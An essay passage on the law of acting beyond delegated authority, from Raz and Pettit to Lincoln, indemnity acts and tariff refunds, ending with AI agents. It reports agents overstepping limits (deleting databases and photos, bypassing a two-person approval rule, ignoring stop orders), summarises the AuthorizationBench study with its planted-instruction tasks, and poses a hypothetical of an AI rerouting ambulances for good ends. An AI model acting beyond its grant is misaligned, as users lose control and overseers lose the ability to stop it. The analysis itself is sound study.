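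Raz also distinguished mistakes about the limits of an authority's jurisdiction, which make its decision void, from other mistakes, which do not. This distinction supports the ultra vires doctrine less than the resemblance suggests, because Raz meant the limits of legitimate authority. On his account, those limits depend largely on where following the authority helps people, and a statute may set different ones.

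Raz made his most useful concession in a 2006 article, *The Problem of Authority*, where he added that a person has authority over others only on matters where it is more important that they decide correctly than that they decide for themselves. Most people would rather choose their own spouse, even if an expert could choose better. So Raz accepts that a decision can belong to someone. But he doesn't show that decisions about a company's contracts or a country's steel mills are like the choice of a spouse, and anyone defending the law's position needs a reason to treat them alike.

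### The kindly master

Philip Pettit, another philosopher, offers one. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argued that a slave with a kindly master is still unfree, even if the master never gives an order. He could interfere whenever he liked, so everything the slave does depends on the master's goodwill. Pettit calls this domination. But interference does not dominate people if they control it. He later gave the example of someone who drinks too much and gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard, to be returned only at a day's notice. A friend who refuses to return it that evening is following the drinker's instructions. If the friend had taken the key without asking, the drinker would be just as sober, but the friend would be in charge.

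Raz's test would treat the two friends much alike if both judged equally well how much the drinker should have. Pettit's account explains why the instruction matters. A delegate who goes beyond the grant only when it does good puts the grantor in the slave's position, treated well for as long as the delegate chooses. Douglas makes nearly the same point in his remark about the kindly President.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, among others, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. On this view, a master who was certain never to interfere would take away no freedom, and real masters are dangerous because they are not so certain. If that is right, the ownership argument becomes the error argument, and a reliable enough delegate could ignore the limits of the grant. Pettit can answer that the slave still has no say in whether the kindness continues, and has every reason to flatter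 the master. That answer is convincing for a President, who commands an army and can veto attempts to restrain him. It is much less convincing for a mine manager who borrows money once and whom the owners can dismiss the next morning. The owners have a complaint about their money, but it would be odd to say that he dominates them.

Pettit's account does not always favour the grantor, either. A tenant who has lost her job is at her landlord's mercy, and the CDC's ban protected her from him. She has reason to want Congress to make the decision only if Congress answers to tenants as well as landlords. The coke supplier in *Re Jon Beauforte* is a harder case, because he was supposed to have checked the company's powers but had no vote in the company and no part in setting their limits. Keeping the decision with the grantor may have justified stopping the company from making panels, but it did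 not justify leaving him unpaid.

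## When does the law accept an unauthorized good act after all?

British law would now make the gown company pay the coke supplier, although its directors would still have exceeded their powers. Legislatures and courts have several other ways of accepting an unauthorized act. The most complete is for the grantor to approve it afterwards.

### Approval after the fact

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a principal can ratify an agent's unauthorized act in words or by conduct, such as keeping goods he was free to send back. His approval generally doesn't bind him if he doesn't know the material facts, such as a price the agent hid. He must also ratify the whole bargain or none of it.

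The agent must have said or shown that he was acting for somebody else. In *Keighley, Maxsted & Co v Durant* (1901), a corn merchant had authority to buy wheat for himself and a firm, up to a set price. He paid more and bought in his own name, though he meant to share the wheat with the firm. The firm agreed to take the wheat and then backed out. The House of Lords held that the firm was not bound, because the seller did not know it was involved when he made the sale.

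In *Bolton Partners v Lambert* (1889), Lambert offered to buy a company's sugar works, and the company's managing director accepted without authority. Lambert withdrew his offer, the company then ratified the acceptance, and the Court of Appeal held him to the deal. This let a company wait to see whether a bargain turned out well before ratifying it. Under the *Restatement*, by contrast, the other party can withdraw at any time before ratification.

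Nobody can ratify an act he could not have authorized, but a legislature can authorize more than Ashbury's shareholders could. President McKinley imposed tariffs in the Philippines in 1898 as a war measure, and officials went on taxing American goods after the peace treaty had made the islands American. The US Supreme Court held that the officials had no power to do this. Importers sued for refunds, but in 1906 Congress ratified the tariffs. In *United States v. Heinszen* (1907), the Court rejected the refund claims because Congress could have authorized the tariffs in the first place.

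### A guardian buys land for his ward

In 1803 President Jefferson's envoys went to Paris hoping to buy New Orleans and agreed to buy the whole of Louisiana for about $15 million. Jefferson was delighted, but he could find no power in the Constitution to acquire foreign territory.

In a letter to a Kentucky senator, *To John C. Breckinridge Monticello, Aug. 12, 1803*, Jefferson called the Louisiana Purchase "an act beyond the Constitution". He compared it to a guardian spending his ward's money on important neighbouring land. When the ward comes of age, the guardian says he did it for the ward's good and claims no right to bind him. The ward may disavow the purchase, leaving the guardian to get out of trouble as best he can. Jefferson wanted Congress to approve the treaty and pay for the land, then join him in asking the nation for a constitutional amendment. He thought this "act of indemnity"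 would strengthen the Constitution by marking its limits more clearly.

Jefferson had correctly identified the grantor. Congress was a delegate under the same Constitution, so its approval could not supply a power that the Constitution withheld from both. But the ward in his comparison would have had little choice. By the time the states voted on an amendment, the United States would have paid for Louisiana and begun to govern it, and refusing would have meant trying to give it back to Napoleon. The people who already lived there, including many Native American nations, would have had no say. Ratification has to come from the person whose powers the delegate used, though the act may affect someone else more.

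Jefferson gave up on openness within a week. After hearing that France might change its mind, he wrote to Breckinridge again on 18 August, asking him to keep quiet about the constitutional problem and let Congress do whatever was necessary in silence. The Senate approved the treaty in October by 24 votes to 7, and Congress never sent the states an amendment. In 1828 Chief Justice Marshall held that the government could acquire territory because it had the powers to make war and treaties. An act that Jefferson considered unauthorized therefore became an ordinary example of an implied power, and the limits he had hoped to mark became less clear.

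### Lincoln's orders of 1861

When Confederate forces fired on Fort Sumter in April 1861, Congress was not in session. President Lincoln summoned it for 4 July. Before it met, he called for volunteers to serve three years and enlarged the regular army and navy, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies. He also blockaded southern ports and let commanders suspend habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a court examine whether his detention is lawful.

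Lincoln told Congress in July that he had taken some of these steps, "whether strictly legal or not", because the public demanded them and the danger required them, and that he trusted Congress to ratify them. He added that he believed Congress could have authorized everything he had done. This was the right legal test, and it made his request much easier to grant than Jefferson's would have been.

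In August Congress approved his orders about the army, navy, militia and volunteers, as if it had given them itself. The act did not mention habeas corpus, on which Congress passed no law until 1863. In the *Prize Cases* of that year, the owners of ships captured in the blockade argued that Lincoln had no power to order it. The Supreme Court upheld the blockade by five votes to four. The majority thought that he had the power all along, and that the act of 1861 would have cured any defect if he had not. The dissenters replied that a later statute could not legalize a seizure that was unlawful when the navy made it.

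Lincoln had a strong case for acting before Congress met, since the rebellion required an immediate response. But he could have summoned Congress for an earlier date, so he was responsible for some of the urgency.

### Breaking the law and admitting it

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke defended prerogative, a ruler's power to act for the public good "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it". He thought legislatures were often too large and slow for emergencies, and gave the example of pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. If a ruler and his people disagreed about whether he had used this power for their good, Locke thought no judge on earth could settle it.

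Locke's prerogative is almost an authority in itself. Britain developed a different practice, in which the unauthorized act remained illegal until Parliament forgave it. After a poor harvest in 1766, the king's ministers banned wheat exports by proclamation while Parliament was away, though a statute allowed them. Lord Camden, who had condemned the seizure of an author's papers in *Entick v Carrington* the year before, was now Lord Chancellor. He defended the ban as at most a "forty days' tyranny". Parliament passed an act to protect those who had ordered the ban or carried it out.

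The constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey described such indemnity acts in *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885). He thought that a minister facing an invasion or a riot might have a duty to break the law. The minister would still act with some care, because he could not be sure that Parliament would forgive him, and it was unlikely to forgive cruelty or spite.

Jefferson took a similar view in an 1810 letter to John Colvin, a writer who had asked whether officers may ever go beyond the law. Jefferson answered that obeying written law was a high duty, but saving the country was a higher one. An officer had to decide at his own risk when to break the law, and then rely on his country to judge him justly. The excuse did not cover officials with minor duties or cases where there was time to act legally.

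One of Jefferson's examples goes further than these limits suggest. Suppose Spain had offered to sell Florida three weeks before Congress was due to meet. Jefferson thought the President should normally wait. But if the President could foresee that one stubborn congressman, John Randolph, would drag out the debate until Spain lost interest, Jefferson thought he should buy Florida and trust Congress to forgive him. In this case the President can ask the grantor but expects the answer to come too late. President Truman's lawyers made much the same complaint about the procedure for seizing steel mills.

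The law professor Oren Gross turned these ideas into a formal model in *Chaos and Rules* (2003). Under this model, officials may break the law if they believe a catastrophe requires it, provided that they openly say what they have done. The public then decides whether to accept it. A legislature might pass an indemnity act, a jury might acquit, or voters might remove the official. Gross prefers this to having judges stretch the law to fit each emergency, because the stretched interpretation remains after the emergency ends. The history of the Louisiana Purchase somewhat supports his view.

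The worry is that forgiveness becomes routine. Locke himself noticed that good rulers could endanger their people's liberty more than bad ones, because less virtuous successors would claim the same freedom. From the late 1720s until 1828, the British Parliament passed an indemnity act almost every year for officeholders who had not taken communion in the Church of England, as the law required. Those officeholders probably expected the next act to pass. The yearly acts did relieve the Dissenters whom this bad law excluded, but they also let Parliament leave it in place for a century.

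Officials may also prefer not to confess. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials approved brutal methods of interrogation, relying on secret legal opinions that the methods were lawful. Congress later gave the interrogators a defence that depended partly on whether they had relied in good faith on legal advice. Gross's model would have required the officials to admit that they were breaking the law, and an official who can find a lawyer to say otherwise has little reason to do that. His model works only if the public might really refuse to approve the act afterwards and the official would suffer for it, and a frightened public does not judge very strictly.

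### Paying for help that nobody asked for

Private law deals with smaller emergencies. Under the English doctrine of agency of necessity, a person may bind an owner, or recover expenses from him, without prior authority. The usual conditions are that

- he could not get the owner's instructions in time,
- the act was reasonably necessary,
- he acted in good faith and for the owner's benefit.

Courts have also normally expected some existing relationship, such as that between a carrier and the owner of the cargo.

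In *Great Northern Railway v Swaffield* (1874), nobody came to collect a horse from a station, so the railway company put it in a stable, and the owner had to pay for the stabling. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a strike delayed a load of tomatoes, and the railway sold them on the spot after some had started to rot. It had to compensate the owner because it could have contacted him and had not tried, even though the sale may have been sensible.

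German law is more generous. Its rules on *negotiorum gestio*, Latin for the management of affairs, are in sections 677 to 687 of the German Civil Code. Suppose a pipe bursts while a homeowner is abroad and a neighbour pays a plumber to mend it. The neighbour can recover his expenses if stepping in was in the owner's interest and matched the owner's actual or presumed wishes. He doesn't need an earlier relationship with the owner. He must tell the owner as soon as he can and, unless delay would be dangerous, wait for a decision. His claim covers the expenses he could reasonably think necessary, so the owner may have to pay even if the repair fails.

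The Code also makes the neighbour liable for any resulting damage if he should have realized that the owner did not want his help, even if he did the work carefully. This rule does not apply where the owner would otherwise fail to perform in time a duty that matters to the public. A person who steps in to avert an imminent danger is liable only for intentional harm or gross negligence. The owner can always approve the help afterwards, which entitles the helper to his expenses.

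The neighbour still has no authority to make contracts in the owner's name. The plumber's contract is with the neighbour, who then claims the money from the owner. If the mine manager in *Hawtayne v Bourne* had paid the labourers with his own money, a German court would probably have made the owners repay him.

The common law is less willing to compensate unrequested help, partly because of its history. English courts long allowed claims for work or expenses only where the defendant had asked for them, or where the judges could pretend he had. Roman law, by contrast, developed its rule for people who looked after the affairs of absent friends. English judges have also worried about strangers who do favours and then send a bill. Lord Justice Bowen made his remark about forcing liabilities on people behind their backs in a case where a man had paid a premium to keep a life-insurance policy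 in force. The court refused to give him a claim on the proceeds.

That fear seems overdone, because the German rules deny an unwanted helper his expenses and sometimes make him pay damages. Judges must still work out what an absent person would have wanted, which is sometimes hard, but common-law courts manage it when the case is clear enough. In *Cotnam v. Wisdom* (1907), surgeons in Arkansas operated on an unconscious man who had been thrown from a streetcar. He died without waking, and the court held that his estate owed them a reasonable fee.

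### Officials who turned out not to hold office

Under the de facto officer doctrine, courts uphold the acts of someone who appeared to hold an office and did its work, even if the appointment was invalid. Otherwise a paperwork mistake in one judge's appointment could undo years of judgments and sentences.

In *Coppard v Customs and Excise Commissioners* (2003), an English judge had heard a case in a part of the High Court where he had no authority to sit. Nobody had noticed, including the judge, and the Court of Appeal let his judgment stand. The court would not have done so if the judge had known that he lacked authority. This exception depends on a shared mistake, whereas Gross's official must know that he is breaking the law and say so.

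American courts have set other limits. In *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886), a Tennessee county board had issued bonds to pay for shares in a railroad, but the law that created the board was invalid. The Supreme Court held that nobody can be a de facto officer of an office that does not legally exist, so the bondholder lost. In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), the Court gave a new hearing to a man who had objected in time to the appointment of his military judges. Nobody would have a reason to object if the de facto officer doctrine defeated even timely objections.

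### Unlawful, but still in force

A court can also find an act unlawful and leave it in force for a while. American courts call this remand without vacatur, meaning that they send a rule back to the agency for correction without cancelling it. They usually consider how serious the error is and how much disruption cancelling the rule would cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025), lower courts generally accept the practice in limited circumstances, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on it.

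Judges sometimes consider the benefits of an unauthorized act when they choose a remedy. In July 2008 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down an EPA rule on air pollution that drifts across state lines, partly because the EPA had exceeded its powers. The agency had expected the rule to prevent about 17,000 premature deaths a year by 2015. In December the court changed the remedy and left the rule in place until the EPA could replace it, to preserve its environmental benefits. The rule stayed in force until the end of 2014, so for six years the court's decision had much the same effect as a grant of power.

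The Fifth Circuit was less accommodating in *Texas Medical Association v. HHS* (2026). Congress had protected patients from surprise bills sent by doctors outside their insurer's network. Three departments wrote rules for calculating a benchmark price that let insurers include contract rates for services the doctor never provided. Some of these "ghost rates" were very low, which lowered the benchmark. The departments warned that vacating the rules would leave no benchmarks until insurers calculated new ones, and that patients might lose their protection in the meantime. The court replied that the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs such cases, "does not embrace a too-big-to-vacate principle". It pointed out that the departments could choose not to enforce the law against insurers who used the old figures for a time.

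Judge Ho agreed with the result but doubted whether courts should be able to cancel a rule for people who have not sued. He argued that one successful challenger can stop a national policy, while the government has to win every case. The Supreme Court had accepted a similar argument about injunctions in *Trump v. CASA* (2025). The administration filed a petition in October. The Supreme Court Report's *Department of Health and Human Services, et al. v. Texas Medical Association* (2026) gives the question presented as whether courts may vacate rules universally and, if so, when.

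In Raw Story's *Trump’s new Supreme Court bid could keep unlawful rules in force* (2026), administrative law expert Aditya Bamzai explained that if the administration wins, an agency could keep applying an unlawful rule to everybody except its challengers, possibly for years. That would be a much cruder exception than remand without vacatur. A judge who remands a rule has at least considered whether the public needs it, but the administration's approach would preserve harmful rules as easily as good ones. The Congressional Research Service adds that fishermen who think a limit on waste water is too lax cannot get useful relief just for themselves, because the rule regulates the polluters.

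In *Ahmed v HM Treasury* (2010), the UK Supreme Court held that ministers had exceeded their powers by ordering a freeze on the assets of suspected terrorists. The government asked the court to suspend its ruling so that banks would not release the money before Parliament could act. Six of the seven judges refused, because the order had never had legal effect and a suspension would only hide that. Parliament passed an emergency act within about two weeks.

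Section 1 of the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 lets judges in England and Wales delay a quashing order, which cancels an unlawful decision, or make it apply only to the future. They must consider the interests of people who relied on the decision and of those who would gain from its cancellation. The government's original bill would have pushed judges towards using these powers, but after opposition in the House of Lords the final Act leaves the choice to them. A future-only order is more troubling than a delayed one, because a person who paid an unlawful charge might win the case and not get the money back.

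### Who has to approve?

The exceptions vary most in whose approval they need and in what they change:

| Exception | Must the grantor approve? | Must the act have been urgent? | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratification | Yes | No | The act becomes valid |
| Indemnity act | Yes | Usually, in practice | The official escapes liability |
| Agency of necessity | No | Yes | The owner is bound or has to pay |
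| German rules on managing another's affairs | No, but the act must suit the owner's interest and likely wishes | No | The owner repays the expenses |
| De facto officer | No | No | The official's acts stand |
| Remand without vacatur; delayed quashing | No | No | The act stays in force for a time |

In all of these exceptions, someone other than the delegate decides whether to accept the act. The railway that sold the tomatoes may have judged the market correctly, but a court still asked why it had not contacted the owner. Most also cover only past acts. Congress approved Lincoln's recruitment of soldiers in 1861 without giving later Presidents the power to raise armies, and under German law a neighbour who mends one pipe does not gain standing permission to look after the house.

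Openness matters most when the grantor has to approve the act, because a grantor cannot properly forgive what he does not know about. It matters less when the purpose is to protect outsiders. A prisoner's sentence or a patient's insurance matters just as much to that person when an official was careless, so courts can protect people who relied on an act without deciding that the official deserved protection.

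### Returning the tariffs

The tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in *Learning Resources* in February 2026 do not fit any of these exceptions well. President Trump claimed that the statute allowed them and never admitted to acting outside the law. Congress could have tried to ratify them, as it ratified the Philippine tariffs in 1906, but it has not, so the importers have a claim to the money they paid.

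The government began paying refunds around 11 May, according to Xinhua's *Trump administration hands back 100 billion USD in tariff refunds* (2026), and had returned about $100 billion, including interest, by the end of July. Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds*, puts the amount repaid as of August at more than $115 billion, out of $166 billion owed to over 330,000 importers. (Estimates of the total differ. Xinhua cites one of up to $175 billion, and Levin's was higher still.)

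Thousands of importers were still waiting for tariff refunds in November. Some had made technical errors in their claims or lacked the right paperwork, and others had imported through a larger company. Many are small businesses that cannot easily afford a lawsuit. Shoppers who paid higher prices because of the tariffs depend on companies to pass the refunds on.

The parties in the tariff refund cases also dispute universal relief. In March Judge Richard Eaton of the Court of International Trade, who hears all the refund cases, ruled that every importer who had paid the tariffs was entitled to a refund, and the next month he ordered refunds for all of them. The government argues that only those who sued should be paid. Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ* reports that it told an appeals court that Supreme Court precedent bars such a broad order. Law360's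 *Cos. Say Trade Court Can Issue Nationwide Tariff Refunds* reports the importers' response that the trade court has nationwide jurisdiction.

The importers have the better case on fairness. They all had to pay, and the government has no more right to keep money from a shop that could not afford a lawyer than from a large retailer that could. If the government won, it would keep some of the money from a tax that Congress never authorized. A class action may avoid the problem by making all the importers parties to one case. On 8 October, Judge Eaton's court allowed it to go ahead, and on 10 November the importers' lawyers asked for an order to repay everyone in the class with interest. The government has until 9 December to respond.

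## What limits are AI agents given, and do they keep to them?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that acts for its user, such as by sending email, editing files or buying groceries. Like a mine manager or a federal agency, it acts under a grant of authority. But different people write the three parts of an agent's grant: the technical permissions on the user's accounts, the user's instructions, and the rules the model's developer trains it to follow.

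### Keys, instructions and rulebooks

Technical permissions determine which files, accounts and tools an agent can reach. Many online services use a standard called OAuth, which lets an application act for a user without the user's password. The application gets a token, a digital pass that covers a fixed set of actions. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that such tokens suit agents badly, because an agent may do things nobody thought to list and may pass part of its job to a second agent. They propose permissions that get narrower each time one agent delegates to another and that depend on circumstances, so that an agent could, for example, read an employee's mail only from inside the company's network.

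An access token may let an agent do much more than its user wants. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that was doing routine work for the company PocketOS and used a token meant for managing internet domains. The token also allowed deletion, and the agent deleted the company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds. The agent had the access to do this but not the authority, as with the attorney's cheques in *Reckitt v Barnett*.

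Users grant their part of the agent's authority in ordinary language, and usually briefly. Someone who writes "fix this bug" has not said which files the agent may change, whether it may install new software, or whether it should show the result before publishing it. The agent has to work out its own implied powers without the long-settled trade customs that horse dealers' agents could rely on.

AI companies write the most general limits. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. A few root rules come first, then OpenAI's other binding rules, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, then the user's. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. For example, the model may swear a little if a user asks it to play a realistic pirate. Subject to the root rules, OpenAI "explicitly delegates all remaining power" to itself, developers and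 users. The model's own messages have no authority, and neither does text it finds on a web page, unless a higher instruction grants it.

OpenAI illustrates the problem of scope with a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. The assistant should consider which of its actions depend on guesses about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. It should control side effects and take extra care with steps that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. If two root rules conflict, it should default to doing nothing. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that it still expects agents to fill in details themselves rather than ask about everything. It revised the document in August 2026, but apart from small edits, the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other subjects, such as how assistants should relate to teenagers.

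The desktop example is realistic. Wang and colleagues report that a user asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.

Anthropic calls the rulebook for its Claude models a constitution. It treats this document as "the final authority" on how the models should behave, and wants any other instruction or training to fit both its letter and its spirit. OpenAI similarly tells its models to disregard an instruction that conflicts with the implied intent of a higher-ranking one, even if it fits that instruction's wording. So under both companies' rules, a user can authorize only what the developer allows, and the model has to interpret its limits according to their purpose, as judges do. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic expects its constitution to change as its thinking does.

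OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe the behaviour the companies want, which their models may not show. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and Anthropic hopes that publishing the constitution will help people tell intended behaviour from unintended. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents keep to their limits.

### A test with 286 temptations

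Emily asks an AI agent to look through her inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. It gives her a sensible list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some emails, all of them promotions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, use this example to argue that an agent can wrong its user without doing any damage. Most safety tests would count Emily's agent as safe, because testers usually look for harm.

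In October 2026 they published a test of their own, AuthorizationBench. They collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions from online forums, news reports, policy documents and research papers. They turned each case into an "authorization contract" that listed the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions outside the authorization. In one task, the user wants the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent completes the task if it reports the right fix, and oversteps if it posts on the forum from the user's account. The researchers judged completion and overstepping separately, much as courts separate merit from legality, so an agent could complete a task and overstep in the same run.

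They then made 242 variants by changing the setting, the harm at stake or the pressure on the agent, for a total of 286 tasks in ten fields, from travel to health care. Every task contained some pressure to overstep. In some, an urgent-looking item sat next to the work the user had asked for, or the proper procedure took more steps than an unauthorized shortcut. In others, someone had planted a malicious instruction in a document the agent would read.

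The agents worked with invented accounts and files. The researchers left the unauthorized action technically possible and made sure that an agent could also finish the job without it. They provided a simulated user, played by another AI model, who answered questions but never volunteered a warning. They tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort (roughly, how much a model thinks before it acts). Each model ran in three agent frameworks, which are the software that gives a model its tools and reports back what happened. The frameworks were OpenHands and two development kits, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The number of runs was therefore

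286 tasks × 4 models × 2 effort levels × 3 frameworks = 6,864.

An AI judge read the record of each run and decided whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had overstepped. A human who checked 100 runs agreed with all 100 verdicts on completion and 97 of the verdicts on overstepping.

### One run in five

The agents exceeded their authorization in 1,315 runs, or 19.2 per cent. The best combination, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's framework, did so in 10.5 per cent of its runs, and GLM 5.3, at the same effort and in the same framework, in 26.6 per cent. The overall rate was almost the same, 19.1 per cent, among runs that completed the task.

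Zhang and colleagues tested agents on tasks built from cases in which agents had gone wrong, and they put a temptation in each task. Many everyday errands contain none, so it is too strong to say, as they do, that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one. However, they counted only the actions on each task's list, so they would have missed an agent that overstepped in some other way.

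The researchers also set the boundaries themselves, and some were debatable. In one task, a user asked an AI agent to send her performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The human checker thought this went too far, but the AI judge did not. Some other instructions had two plausible readings, only one of which the user meant. An agent that chose the wrong one could count as overstepping, although the rule in *Ireland v Livingston* would protect an honest mistake of that kind. A court would probably find fewer oversteps than the researchers did.

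A configuration that overstepped on a task tended to do so again. When the researchers gave 30 of the tasks to every configuration three times, 24.3 per cent of the 720 pairings of task and configuration included at least one overstep. If every run had carried an independent 19.2 per cent risk, the figure would have been about 47 per cent. This suggests that the agents were consistently misjudging particular situations.

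Extra reasoning did not help overall:

| Model | Overstepped, low effort | Overstepped, high effort | Asked the user something before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% | 8.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% | 30.0% |
| All | 19.3% | 19.1% | 31.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less when it reasoned more, and Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more. Both changes were probably real, although the total stayed flat. A model that reasons longer may notice a limit it would have missed, but it may also find more things to do or better excuses for doing them. The figures don't show which of these happened.

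The researchers also compared 91 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the unauthorized act would do direct harm, such as leaking private data or losing money, and in the other it would do none. The agents overstepped in 17.9 per cent of runs where the act would do direct harm and 20.8 per cent where it would not, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The small gap is uncomfortable because a good human assistant would take much more care over medical records than over a stray thumbs-up on a web page. Across the whole benchmark, more than a third of the oversteps came in tasks with no direct harm, so a test for damage alone would have missed them.

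In a second set of 87 pairs, agents overstepped less often when faced with planted malicious instructions (17.6 per cent) than under ordinary pressures (23.5 per cent), and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It may arise because developers have trained models to distrust planted commands, whereas doing more than was asked can look like good service.

### Does asking first help?

Agents overstepped in 14.0 per cent of the runs in which they asked the user something before finishing, and in 21.6 per cent of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the framework, the effort level and the field. This correlation does not show that asking prevents overstepping, because agents may ask more readily when a limit is easy to see, and they might have kept to those limits anyway. Claude Sonnet 5 asked in about 40 per cent of its runs at low effort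 and 51 per cent at high effort, yet it overstepped more often at high effort.

Many of the questions also came too late. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked the user something, every question came after the first overstep. By then, only ratification could authorize the act, and the researchers had told the simulated user not to give it. If an agent admitted to an unauthorized act, the user told it to stop and finish.

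This simulated user replied at once, knew exactly where the limits were and never changed her mind. Real users are harder to consult because they may be asleep, may not have thought about the limit until the agent raises it, and get tired of questions. Zhang and colleagues accept that only studies with real people could show whether asking causes agents to overstep less.

### What users complain about

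*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) studied real users through 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight communities on Reddit, a discussion website. Most of these communities discuss coding tools or AI agents. The researchers used a language model to find posts in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. In a sample that the researchers also read themselves, about 95 per cent of the posts the model flagged did describe such a failure, but the model missed about a third of the failures.

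It identified 4,367 posts containing 6,623 failures. In 498 of those failures (7.5 per cent), the agent expanded the task beyond what the user wanted, and in 276 (4.2 per cent) it took a consequential step without asking. The agent asked when it should have proceeded in only 81 (1.2 per cent). The largest category, at 15.4 per cent, was agents that kept running without making progress.

These percentages are shares of complaints, so they do not show how often agents overstep. Users complained about missing questions more than three times as often as about needless ones, but this does not show that agents ask too rarely, since few people would write a post about a needless question that took a few seconds to answer. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, who read short scenarios about the failures and reported which they had experienced. The number of these users who had experienced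 a failure had almost no relation to how often it appeared on Reddit.

The survey participants rated needless questions among the least serious failures, at 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. The failures they considered most serious tended to be those they expected to be hardest to notice, and acting without permission was one of these. If they are right, users will never notice some of the worst oversteps and so will not post about them.

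Even an overstep that a user can undo makes extra work for them. One participant discarded all of an agent's changes, made the small intended fix by hand, and from then on checked every change instead of trusting the agent's summary. They called the failure only slightly serious and were fairly likely to delegate such work again.

### Borrowed authority and missing brakes

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues published a taxonomy of incidents serious enough to reach two public databases of AI failures. They sorted 695 of them into 12 overlapping types. The most common, with 261 incidents, was an agent going beyond what the user understood he had delegated. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. Like the Reddit figures, these are counts of reports, and the researchers draw no conclusions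 from them about how common each failure is. The incidents involve ordinary chatbots as well as agents that work alone.

In another 44 incidents, authority spread beyond its original purpose over time, which a short test like AuthorizationBench cannot capture. In December 2025 Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a bug, and Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access. This let it bypass Amazon's usual rule that two people must approve a change to a live system. Kiro deleted and rebuilt part of the system, and a service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. The engineer had that access because of their position, and nobody seems to have decided that an agent should have it too.

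Wang and colleagues use such cases to question the common remedy of making agents ask for approval. An agent may skip the approval step, or inherit the rights of the person who was supposed to approve its actions. The one action that matters may have no approval step before it. People may also start approving requests without reading them. These failures help explain why AuthorizationBench's results for the simulated user are probably too encouraging.

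A prohibition in the user's instructions can fail as well. A company founder told Replit's coding agent to change nothing, and it deleted his live database. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent treats a typed prohibition as one request among several, so a real boundary has to be somewhere the agent cannot override it. That is sensible but may not be enough, since Amazon's two-person rule was supposed to be such a boundary.

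It can also be difficult to take back an AI agent's authority, whereas the owners of a mine could expect a manager to stop when they dismissed him. A director at Meta who works on AI alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend, saw an agent deleting her email in bulk and repeatedly ordered it from her phone to stop. It kept going, and had deleted more than 200 messages by the time she reached her computer and shut it down.

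### Oversteps meant to help

None of these three studies tested beneficial overreach on the scale of President Truman's steel seizure or the CDC's eviction ban. Wang and colleagues excluded incidents in which the agent caused no actual failure or harm, so an agent that exceeded its instructions and did only good could not appear in their data. Mittal and colleagues looked for complaints, and a user who likes an unrequested extra has no reason to complain.

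AuthorizationBench comes closest, because it includes harmless oversteps like the one in Emily's inbox. But an act that does no direct harm may do no good either, and the researchers did not vary how much good an overstep would do. They also recorded what each agent did without classifying why, so an agent that misread its instructions got the same mark as one that understood the limit and crossed it for the user's benefit. That difference matters for predicting what the agent would do with more power.

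It is therefore hard to extrapolate from these small tasks to large ones. The similar rates with and without harm suggest that higher stakes alone do not make agents much more careful. But the tasks lasted only a few minutes, and an agent that posts on a forum without permission might still refuse to take over a power station. A better test would give an agent a limit that it clearly understands, an unauthorized way to prevent a serious harm, and a user who cannot answer in time. Researchers could build such a test from Zhang and colleagues' simulated environment, which is designed to let others add new kinds of pressure.

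## Which of the law's reasons hold for an AI delegate?

Suppose a city's hospitals use an AI agent to run their outpatient appointments. Its instructions are to book, move and cancel appointments so that patients see a doctor promptly. It can see how full each hospital is and, because somebody gave its account wider access than it needed, it can also edit the status page that tells ambulance crews which emergency departments to use. Crews normally drive to the nearest one. After a few months, the AI calculates that it could save about 25 lives a year by editing the page to send some crews to a quieter hospital ten minutes further away.

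In this imaginary case, an AI would do a great deal of good by overstepping its authority, and it may well be right about that. Zhang and colleagues did not test such a case.

### Incidental, listed or major?

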